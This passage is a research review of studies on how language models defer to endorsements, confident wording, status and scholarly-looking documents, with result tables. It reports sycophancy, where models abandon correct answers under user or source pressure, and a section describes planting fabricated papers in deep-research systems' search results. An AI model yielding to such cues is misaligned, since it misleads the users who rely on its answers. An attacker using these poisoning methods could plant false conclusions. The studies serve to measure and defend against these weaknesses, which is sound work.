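The endorsement had less effect in the system message than in the note in every model, and in two models it also had less effect than in the document. Vouching is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the distance between the endorsement and the question also changed, and Ni found that position alone can have a large effect. The results for retrieved documents are the most concerning in practice, because anyone who publishes a web page can call its contents verified.

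### Removing the response to authority

While a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Kumar and Chopra averaged these lists over prompts in which the source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average over the same questions without a note. The difference is an activation direction, v. They removed it from the model's activity with

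h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h is the original list, h′ is the altered one, and h · v measures how far h points along v. Setting α to 1 removes that component completely. They built a second direction in the same way from the user's wrong claims, and tested the effect of each on both kinds of prompt.

| Change in wrong answers (points) | Direction removed | After the source's claim | After the user's claim |
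|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Deference to sources and agreement with users seem to be partly separate processes. Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place, though removing the source direction in OLMo-3.1 also reduced agreement with users. A developer who measures only sycophancy towards users could therefore miss the larger problem of deference to sources. The method did not work in every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction linked to the model's assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, and none of the directions tested gave reliable control over Gemma-4.

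As a possible remedy, Kumar and Chopra tried removing a broader authority direction, built from both correct and wrong endorsements. This cut Qwen3.5's error rate after a wrong endorsement from 42.7 to 5.2%. The rate fell less in OLMo-2 (82.8 to 53.3%), OLMo-3.1 (83.4 to 64.0%) and GPT-OSS (59.9 to 44.0%), and barely changed in Gemma-4. Some of the recoveries were doubtful. For example, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added the correct year after an answer marker, and the scoring program counted the answer as right.

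A test for side effects, using 300 MMLU-Pro questions and 200 school mathematics problems, detected no loss of accuracy in the altered models. With so few questions, however, it could have missed a drop of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the models could still learn from a correct source after the direction was removed. As they built it, the direction represents what correct and wrong endorsements have in common, so removing it may make a model ignore both. That would lower both the yield rate and the correction rate, and a model that searches the web would lose much of the benefit of searching.

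Mammen and colleagues built their direction from writing style, by comparing correct answers written like a professor's with correct answers written like a high-school student's. None of the answers mentioned anyone's title. A physician's wrong endorsement lowered accuracy on a second set of medical questions, and subtracting this direction brought accuracy back towards its original level. Because a direction based on style weakened the effect of a title, the models probably represent style and title in related ways. Here too, the published results cover only wrong endorsements.

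### Track records

A source's track record is more direct evidence of its accuracy than its title. A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly but not use that judgement. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, separated these two failures for real news outlets. Zhang and colleagues separated them using invented sources, about which no model could have prior opinions.

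They tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios. In one, for example, the question is whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer's report supports the upper cabinet (A) and another's supports the lower (B). In eight earlier cases, one observer was right seven times and the other four times. Zhang and colleagues then exchanged the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured

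history swap = P(model chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B when A's source has the better record)

A model that always follows the source with the better track record scores 100 points, and one that ignores track records scores 0. If the two reports were the only evidence, the odds by Bayes' theorem would be 7 to 1 in favour of the better source's report, because an observer who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information. Zhang and colleagues did not define either choice as correct, because each scenario also included a trusted record from earlier in the day, which a model might reasonably give some weight.

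The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Evidence quality is the effect of showing an object's full identifying label instead of part of it. Independence is the effect of basing the reports on separate observations instead of a shared one. Text order is the effect of which report comes first, and a negative number means the model favoured the later report.

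| Model | Identified the better record | History swap | Evidence quality | Independence | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | −28.1 |
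| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both identify the source with the better track record. When the records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time, but Qwen3.8-27B never did. Trust in the earlier record might justify some of this lack of response, but it can't justify Qwen3.5-27B's choices. The order of the text, which carried no information about the binder, shifted those choices by 44 points, while the track records shifted them by less than one point.

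Thinking may explain part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with thinking off, but used the providers' settings for models they accessed over the internet. GPT-5.4 was one of those models and still scored only 6.3, so the settings alone may not explain the difference.

GPT-6 Sol's small independence effect is also misleading on its own. In another test, a second messenger passed on either the first messenger's observation or a separate one. The separate observation changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 58.7 and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. Repeating the same messenger's report, which adds no evidence, changed GPT-5.4's choices by 2.7 points but Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3. A model's response to a cue therefore depends on how the evidence is arranged, and one number can't describe its trust in sources generally.

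#### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change these weights in three Qwen models by adding text just before the question. None of the additions contained new evidence.

| History swap (points) | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
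| Same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. Models were also not to count repeated reports as separate confirmation or rely on text order alone. In the two larger models, restating the facts helped, and adding the rule helped much more. In Qwen3.5-27B, the combination also raised the effect of evidence quality from 2.8 to 16.0 points and the effect of independence from 9.3 to 25.1. The smallest model still ignored track records, but the effect of a separate second observation rose from 35.0 to 58.2 points.

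These models could apparently use the records but did not do so unprompted. Adding a few sentences was enough to fix this, although the same fix may not work in every model. In a separate test, swapping the histories still had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when the exact counts of correct reports were placed before the question.

Instructions worked less well when a model had to assess the evidence for itself. Pradhan and Goley gave six models a checklist naming the exact statistical flaws to look for in the study's workplace chats. The checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39 on the study's index, but it also reduced reliance on valid ones by 0.18. Qwen 32B and OLMo relied more on both kinds when given the checklist. When the prompt states a track record of seven out of eight, a model only has to weigh it, but it has to work out for itself that a confidence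 interval is impossible.

### Status between AI agents

Models increasingly exchange messages with other models, and developers often give them roles such as manager or reviewer. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether an agent is more persuasive when it has the senior role. The agents played 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and human raters agreed that 96.5% of the paired characters differed in status. One agent tried to change the other's mind on a subject such as health or finance, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded.

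| Persuasion success | Junior persuader | Senior persuader | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

The senior agent did better in every model, but its advantage was far smaller than the verified source's in Kumar and Chopra's trivia test. The advantage was smaller in the larger version of each model family that Vijjini and colleagues compared. It also narrowed slightly over the conversation in some models. In Qwen 2.5, it fell from 5.9 points at the fifth turn to 5.1 at the fifteenth.

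Some of the advantage may come from the messages themselves, because each agent knew its own role and a model playing a principal may have written more forcefully than one playing a teacher. The listener was also playing a role, and may have yielded because it expected a teacher to defer to a principal. GPT-5's verdicts on persuasion are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with them in only about four out of five conversations.

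Vijjini and colleagues also described the effect of status in the prompt and asked the agents not to show it. The gap in success between senior and junior persuaders shrank from 2.5 points to 0.2 for GPT-5, but only from 6.1 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the instruction also removed nearly all persuasion among GPT-5 agents, including any that rested on good arguments. Their success rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6% for junior persuaders and from 18.2% to 1.8% for senior ones.

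## How far do confident wording and professional presentation move a model?

Besides the speaker's titles and track record, a message has cues in its wording and format, such as how certain the speaker sounds or whether the text looks like a forum post or a scientific paper. These cues are even easier to fake than a credential. Anyone can add "I am very sure" to a sentence, and a language model can turn any claim into a paper with an abstract and a table of results.

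### Twenty-one ways to give an opinion

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of such wordings. It tested 14 open-weight models, from a one-billion-parameter model to Llama 4 Maverick, on 42,608 short factual questions. Each question appeared by itself, with a correct opinion added, and with a wrong opinion added. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, without reasoning, and a program checked each reply against the right answer.

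The opinion came in 21 wordings, which the researchers grouped into eight dimensions. In the expertise dimension, the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in a different area or no expert, and always went on to say "I think the answer is X". Other dimensions varied how sure the user was, who the opinion came from, how much was at stake and whether the user would be evaluating the reply. For each dimension, Seo and colleagues calculated

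range = highest accuracy for any wording − lowest accuracy for any wording

A range near zero means that the choice of wording made little difference to how far the models followed the opinion, though they may still have followed it.

The models did follow the user's opinion. Averaged over nine topics, they gave up 19.5% of their correct answers when the user endorsed a wrong one (the yield rate) and corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when the user endorsed the right one (the correction rate). Simply having an opinion in the prompt accounts for only a small part of these rates. The models lost 4.5% of their correct answers even when the user endorsed the right answer, and corrected 9.6% of their wrong answers when the user endorsed a wrong one.

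Seo and colleagues rated each question's difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer it.

| Reference models that answered correctly | Yield rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| One | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Two | 24.7% | 61.5% |
| All three | 12.2% | 60.8% |

The models gave up correct answers more often on hard questions, where doubt was more warranted. Some of the switching may also be an artefact of the wrong answers, which another model had written. On "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", 84% of responses switched from correct to incorrect, but on questions like this the "wrong" answer was sometimes just a broader or narrower label than the expected one, such as "reptile" or "viper" for a snake.

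Accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points across the three wordings of the user's claimed expertise, whether the opinion was right or wrong. Social pressure and the user's authority over the model had equally small effects, and the stakes changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Accuracy varied most with expressed confidence, the source of the opinion, and whether the wording presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model.

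That last effect was very large. "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. But this is probably not persuasion, because the user has already said what "we" think, so a model that repeats it has answered the question correctly. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may change the task, and one of their comparisons suggests that it does. When the user began with "We think the answer is X" but then asked "What do *you* think the answer is?", the large effect disappeared. On the hardest questions, with a correct opinion, accuracy was 70% when the user asked what "we" think and 50 to 52% when the user asked what "you" think, whether the opinion began with "we" or "I".

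### How certain the speaker sounds

Users' opinions influenced the models less when they were hedged. On the hardest questions, the models got 38% right when the user suggested the right answer but was "not very sure" of it, the lowest figure for any of the 21 wordings. They got at least 50% right when the user said "I think". Hedging also made wrong opinions less harmful, which is consistent with the effect of assertive wording in Ni's experiment.

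The hedged and confident users in this study were right equally often, because the researchers put the same answers into every wording. The models had no access to this information, so it was reasonable for them to give hedged opinions less weight. A model makes a clearer mistake when it abandons a well-supported answer because a stranger sounds certain.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 questions with no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe…") and convictions ("I am convinced…"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Dubois and colleagues concluded that sycophancy rises steadily with the user's certainty. Their estimates, in log-odds, were −0.14 for statements, 0.72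 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions.

Nearly all of that rise comes in the step from statements to beliefs, which probably doesn't measure certainty. "I believe al dente pasta is preferable" is, if anything, less certain than "Al dente pasta is preferable", but it adds a person who holds the view and might like to hear it confirmed. The step from "I believe" to "I am convinced" isolates certainty better, and the rise there is only 0.10. The grades also covered flattery and validation, so a higher score could reflect a warmer tone with no change in the model's position.

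Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared opposite nudges at three levels of certainty, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". They scored each model by

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | nudged towards it) / P(answer | nudged away from it)]

S is 0 if the nudge makes no difference, and 1 if the model gives the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. The researchers added 0.000001 to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero.

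One of the three tasks was to choose the better of two responses, as developers ask model judges to do. The models could write only a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning first. All six were swayed more on this task than when judging personal conflicts posted on Reddit. Average scores ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6, equivalent to choosing a response 1.8 times as often, to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3.

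Mistral almost always followed the user when commands expressed high certainty. Its score of 5.97 implies that it chose response A in about 93% of 500 comparisons when nudged towards it and in none when nudged away. Taken literally, the score is a ratio of almost a million to one, but most of that comes from the added constant. If Mistral had chosen A just once when nudged away, the score would have been about 2.7.

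Scores generally rose with certainty, most consistently for commands. In Llama 4 Scout, the score for commands rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high, while nudges phrased as questions never scored above 0.06. A command gives no evidence about which response is better, so a model that complies may be obeying an instruction without being persuaded.

A user's certainty can also make a model less likely to agree. On contested questions from debate websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.35 when users expressed high certainty, which corresponds to saying "yes" less than half as often when nudged towards "yes" as when nudged away from it. This is still a response to the cue, and a model that automatically resists confident users is no better at weighing reasons than one that automatically agrees with them.

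In this task the confident speaker was the user, but a model acting as a judge can also find confident or hedged language in the answers it grades. Models can detect such language. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick estimated how likely a speaker thought a statement was, and it ranked hedges such as "highly likely" much as people do. EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tests whether such phrases affect a judge's verdicts on single answers and on pairs of answers. A judge grading correctness should give "Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" the same mark, but the hedge may be useful evidence when the judge is choosing which of two unfamiliar claims to believe.

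### Why other studies find stronger effects of authority

The 2-point range for expertise seems hard to reconcile with the steep gradient in Mammen and colleagues' study, or with Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" result, but the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Who has the credential | Questions and answers | Effect of a stronger credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | The user | Short factual questions; a word or phrase | Accuracy changes by at most 2 points |
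| Mammen and colleagues | A third party | Exam questions; probability of each option | Drop after wrong advice grows from 2 to 36 points (DeepSeek-R1 model, MedQA) |
| Kumar and Chopra | An unnamed source | Two-option trivia; one short sentence | Errors rise from 13% to at least 66% (Gemma-4, weakest note against "verified") |
| Ni | A third party | Exam questions; a few sentences of reasoning | Errors after a bare claim rise by about 10 points |

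The clearest difference is whether the credential belongs to the user or a third party. Seo and colleagues' study includes both cases. "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 points when X was wrong, more than any other wording except the one that asked what "we" think. A user claiming the same expertise must therefore have lowered accuracy less, but the difference is smaller than 16 points. The 16 points are a drop from accuracy with no opinion, while the 2 points are the spread between three versions of a user's opinion, all of which also affected accuracy. The verbs also differ, because the expert "said" the answer and the user only "thinks" it.

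*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Models followed users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and the researchers found no sign that the models represented that expertise internally. They also found that "I believe" swayed models more than "They believe". Attributing an opinion to someone other than the user therefore doesn't by itself give it more influence, but it seems to when that person has a credential.

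Seo and colleagues' prompts give no evidence of either expert's credibility, so such evidence can't explain the contrast within their data. It may explain why other studies found larger effects. Kumar and Chopra called their source verified, and a sample prompt from Mammen and colleagues introduces the professor's opinion with the word "Hint", which suggests that the opinion is meant to help. But if the "Hint" label appeared at every level of expertise, it can't have produced the gradient.

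The type of question can't account for the results in the table, since algebra problems, medical exams and trivia all have definite answers. Seo and colleagues suggest that type matters because earlier studies included disputable questions, such as who was the father of physics. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation, because all three reference models could answer about half of Seo and colleagues' questions, whereas several of Mammen and colleagues' models were close to guessing and had more reason to defer. But difficulty isn't a sufficient explanation, because the effect of a user's claimed expertise stayed small even on the hardest questions.

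The answer format may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. Mammen and colleagues' models only had to favour one of the listed answer letters, while Seo and colleagues' had to produce the answer, although the opinion supplied the words for it. Neither study let the models reason before answering. The choice of models is less likely to explain the difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. On MedQA, a physician's endorsement of the right answer raised Llama's score from 31% to 94%, while a first-year student's endorsement lowered it by about 4 points.

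The best explanation so far is therefore whether the credential belongs to the user or to a third party, but no experiment in the table isolates this factor. An experiment could isolate it by keeping the questions and the verb the same and changing only whether "a physician" or "I, a physician" says the answer is B.

### False medical claims in notes and posts

Professional presentation seems to have a large effect in medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts that contained false medical claims. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, these came from three collections. The first consisted of real hospital discharge notes, to each of which two physicians added one made-up recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. The second was 140 examples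 of misinformation that physicians selected from public forums. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the third as 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those in social media posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

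The comparison can't establish that, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Forum myths are often strange (one recommended rectal garlic), and the training data may include articles debunking them. The discharge note's advice to drink cold milk is milder and was new to the models. The clinical scenarios also fit Klang's explanation poorly, because physicians wrote them too and models seldom accepted their false claims. The obvious test is to put the same cold-milk advice in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

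The models differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall and Gemma-3-4B about 64%. On average, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45%, while those above 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that the specialised medical models did consistently worse than the general ones.

#### Bad arguments or familiar phrases?

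Omar and colleagues also attached ten kinds of fallacious argument to the claims, and most of them lowered acceptance. An appeal to popularity, which said that many people supported the claim, reduced it from 32% to roughly one in eight. Two kinds raised it slightly. Science-Based Medicine gives acceptance rates of 35% when a senior clinician endorsed the claim and 34% after a "slippery slope" warning about the consequences of ignoring it.

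A drop of about 20 points suggests that the phrase itself acted as a warning. Popular support is at worst a useless reason to believe a medical claim, so recognizing it as a bad argument should not normally lower belief in the claim. Texts that discuss misinformation often use lines like "many people agree" as examples of fallacies, and models may have learned that the claims attached to them tend to be false.

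The models' attempts to identify fallacies fit that reading. They detected more than 80% of the fallacies in prompts written to contain one, but some also reported fallacies in up to 62% of neutral prompts. A model with that many false alarms doesn't distinguish well between good and bad reasoning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could write a sound argument that uses the familiar phrases ("most doctors agree, because four large trials found…") and a fallacious one that avoids them. A model that judges reasoning should prefer the sound one.

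The 3-point effect of authority is also less certain than it looks, because the question changed along with the endorsement. The neutral prompt asked whether a recommendation contained anything medically incorrect, while the authority prompt asked whether the statement was correct. If the second question makes models more suspicious, the endorsement's own effect may be much larger than 3 points. The accounts also differ on who endorsed the claim. Science-Based Medicine quotes a prompt about "a senior clinician", whereas Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes one in which the user is the clinician. Omar and colleagues rephrased each template several times and may have used both. Reporting the results for each version separately would help to show whether it matters who has the credential.

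### When a research system finds a fake paper

A deep-research system is a model that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether such systems accept a false conclusion more readily when it looks scholarly. They invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. For a question about simulating catalysts, they invented a new command in a chemistry program and claimed that it solved the problem and that 92% of research groups had adopted it.

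A model then wrote up each false conclusion as a paper, a blog post, a news article and a social media post, attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority. Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the search results of two open-source systems, each running on three models. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No report did so without the added documents. With up to three added documents, the endorsement rates were as follows.

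| Style and authority | Length in words | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, high | 1,200–2,000 | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium | 1,200–2,000 | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low | 1,200–2,000 | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high | 700–1,100 | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high | 450–800 | 44.0% | 34% |
| Post, high | 120–300 | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source systems, the gap between papers and posts was 23.5 points and the gap between high and low authority was 14.8. Zhu and colleagues concluded that presentation as a paper was the stronger cue. In Gemini Deep Research, authority was the stronger cue, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for presentation as a paper. Gemini received the documents as uploaded files instead of search results, so the ranking of the two cues may depend on the system or on how it receives the documents.

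The experiment also did not isolate style from length and content. The authority comparison is fairly clean, because the generator was told to write equally well for every institution and to change only the publisher's name, the web address and similar details. Across styles, however, the catalyst paper reported tests on 100 systems and a fall in error from 5.8 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole, while the post gave only the headline figures. A longer document offers more apparent evidence and more text for a search to match, and in both columns longer styles had higher adoption. Blogs did better than news articles, which fits a response to detail better than a response to prestige. Testing a 1,500-word post or a 200-word abstract would help to separate these two effects.

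The models could check the false conclusions. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web access had each judged its central claim false or unsupported. Three of those models also powered the open-source research systems, which endorsed the same conclusions in 50 to 76% of reports when the documents were high-authority papers. Pradhan and Goley found the same gap between what models can detect and what they accept when they tested impossible statistics.

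The systems also adopted the false conclusion more often when they had less chance to check it. They did so in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared at the start of the research, 44.2% when they appeared partway through, and 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the system wrote its report. The test used only high-authority papers. Repeating it with low-authority posts would show whether the systems rely more on prestige when they have less chance to look for other evidence.

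## Does more reasoning make a model weigh the argument more and the cue less?

If persuasion works in language models as it did in the Missouri students, more opportunity to think should increase S, the effect of argument quality, and reduce A, the effect of the source. Increasing S takes more than becoming harder to persuade, since a model that ignored every message would resist all bad arguments but have an S of zero. The model has to reject more bad arguments without also rejecting more good ones. Most experiments on reasoning use only wrong advice, so they can't show whether a model became more discriminating or just harder to persuade.

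### What the extra text is for

A chain of thought only partly resembles elaboration, because a model can use it to justify a conclusion that a cue suggested. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found chains of thought that used calculation errors or invented facts to reach the answer a user or professor had proposed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that four reasoning models showed little sign of agreeing with the user's suggestion before they started reasoning and more as they went on, so a cue can take effect through the reasoning.

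The amount of thinking is also hard to control. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000 even with a limit of zero. An experimenter who recorded only the limits would have thought the amounts of thinking were very different when they were nearly equal.

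Kraishan tested models on 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number mentioned before an estimate. The decisions contain no arguments, but the irrelevant features resemble peripheral cues. In all four model families, reasoning models were at least as sensitive to these features as the comparison models without reasoning, and sensitivity did not reliably fall as models used more tokens. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced the influence of the arbitrary number in all five decisions that had one. Five decisions are too few to be sure (p = .057), but what a model does with the extra text may matter more than how much it writes. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, the length of the reasoning also poorly predicted whether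 a model gave in to pressure.

### Reasoning and resistance

*Reasoning or Rambling?* tested three models that let users turn thinking on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B. Each began with a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and another model argued for a wrong one. Turning thinking on in the model being persuaded reduced the share of persuasion attempts that succeeded by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reduction was 10.4 points when the message also included the persuader's written thinking.

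That larger reduction may have occurred because thinking made recipients less influenced by length, or simply because there was more persuasion to prevent. In a separate test, messages alone succeeded 46.3% of the time, messages with the persuader's thinking 65.8%, and messages with meaningless padding of the same length 62.3%. Length therefore accounts for much of the influence of the added material. Repeating the conclusion over and over worked best, at 70.9%. Sending padded messages to the same model with thinking on and off would help to show which explanation is right.

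More recent reasoning models have also tended to keep their correct answers when challenged. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged correct answers eight times in a row with replies such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this." Eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without a thinking mode. The reasoning models' average accuracy during the challenges ranged from 86.3% for Claude 4.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.1, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because these models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways and also answered more questions correctly at the start.

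Feng and colleagues come closer to measuring A. They suggested a wrong answer to six models, attributing it either to the user ("I think the answer might be…") or to a Stanford professor, and asked the models either to answer directly or to reason step by step. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested answer on questions they had answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Switched to the wrong answer (%) | User, direct | Professor, direct | User, reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
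|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 50.4 | 14.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 77.3 | 23.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 50.7 | 25.1 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 21.8 | 1.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3 | 83.9 | 8.2 | 20.7 |

With reasoning, the professor's advantage over the user fell from 46 points to 12 in Qwen, from 45 to 20 in GPT-3.5 and from 28 to 9 in Gemma. In log-odds, it fell by about half in all three models, so the lower starting rates don't explain the change. This is the best evidence for the predicted fall in A. But reasoning made Claude more likely to follow both speakers and left the gap between them at 8 points. In o3-mini, the gap shrank in percentage points but grew in log-odds, from 1.6 to 2.3. o3-mini is built to reason before it answers, so it may have reasoned even when asked for a direct answer.

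The suggestions came without reasons, so the experiment can't measure S.

### Does reasoning also help models accept good advice?

Reasoning looks less helpful in experiments that include correct advice. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models answered a question, read the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, step-by-step reasoning reduced the yield rate from 63.9% to 36.5%. But it also made the models less likely to correct a mistake when the peers were right. A prompt that instead asked the models to reconsider at the end lowered the yield rate to 41.2% and the correction rate from 52.7% to 33.4%.

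Qu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the reasoning from their first answer, which was still visible when they answered again. Similarly, when Ni's model could see its earlier reasoning, it was less likely to abandon correct answers but also less likely to fix wrong ones.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same trade-off in 23 models, with one exception. The models answered after a group of peers had unanimously given either a right or a wrong answer. Five prompts designed to reduce conformity, all requiring an immediate answer, lowered the correction rate whenever they significantly lowered the yield rate. The effect of asking the models to reason first varied by question.

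| Effect of reasoning first (points) | Yield rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mathematics and physical sciences | −7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, subjects that depend on recall | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA, very hard science questions | −4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | −5.9 | −7.3 |

Both rates improved only on questions where models could often work out the answer. Recall questions can't be worked out by reasoning, and the models averaged only 36.9% accuracy on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after seeing the difference between datasets, but a second rater who knew only the classification rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

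The improvement may have little to do with how the models treated their peers. The "initially wrong" answers came from models that had answered immediately, and reasoning could have fixed many of them even if the peers had said nothing. Hussain and Nielbo did not test reasoning without peers, so we don't know how many. The peers also gave no reasons in this test, so it shows that reasoning can provide an independent check on a claim, but not that it helps a model judge someone else's argument.

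### Asking a model how confident it is

Stating one's confidence might encourage reflection, and in people, repeatedly expressing an attitude can strengthen resistance to persuasion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested this on models as part of a broader study organised around a classic framework in communication research, which divides communication into source, message, channel and receiver.

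GPT-4o wrote persuasive messages for false answers to yes-or-no questions, and six models received up to four of these messages in a row. The questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a post was hateful. After each message, a separate prompt checked the model's answer. The table shows the average turn at which the answer changed. A change that appeared only in a final check counts as 5, and no change counts as 6.

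| Average turn of change | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment and asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Averaged over six variations in source, message and receiver, the models resisted less in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. With the basic messages, Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. The main exceptions were the two models that had changed their answers soonest on general knowledge and medicine. Mistral 7B's resistance on medical questions, for example, rose from 4.7% to 28.1%.

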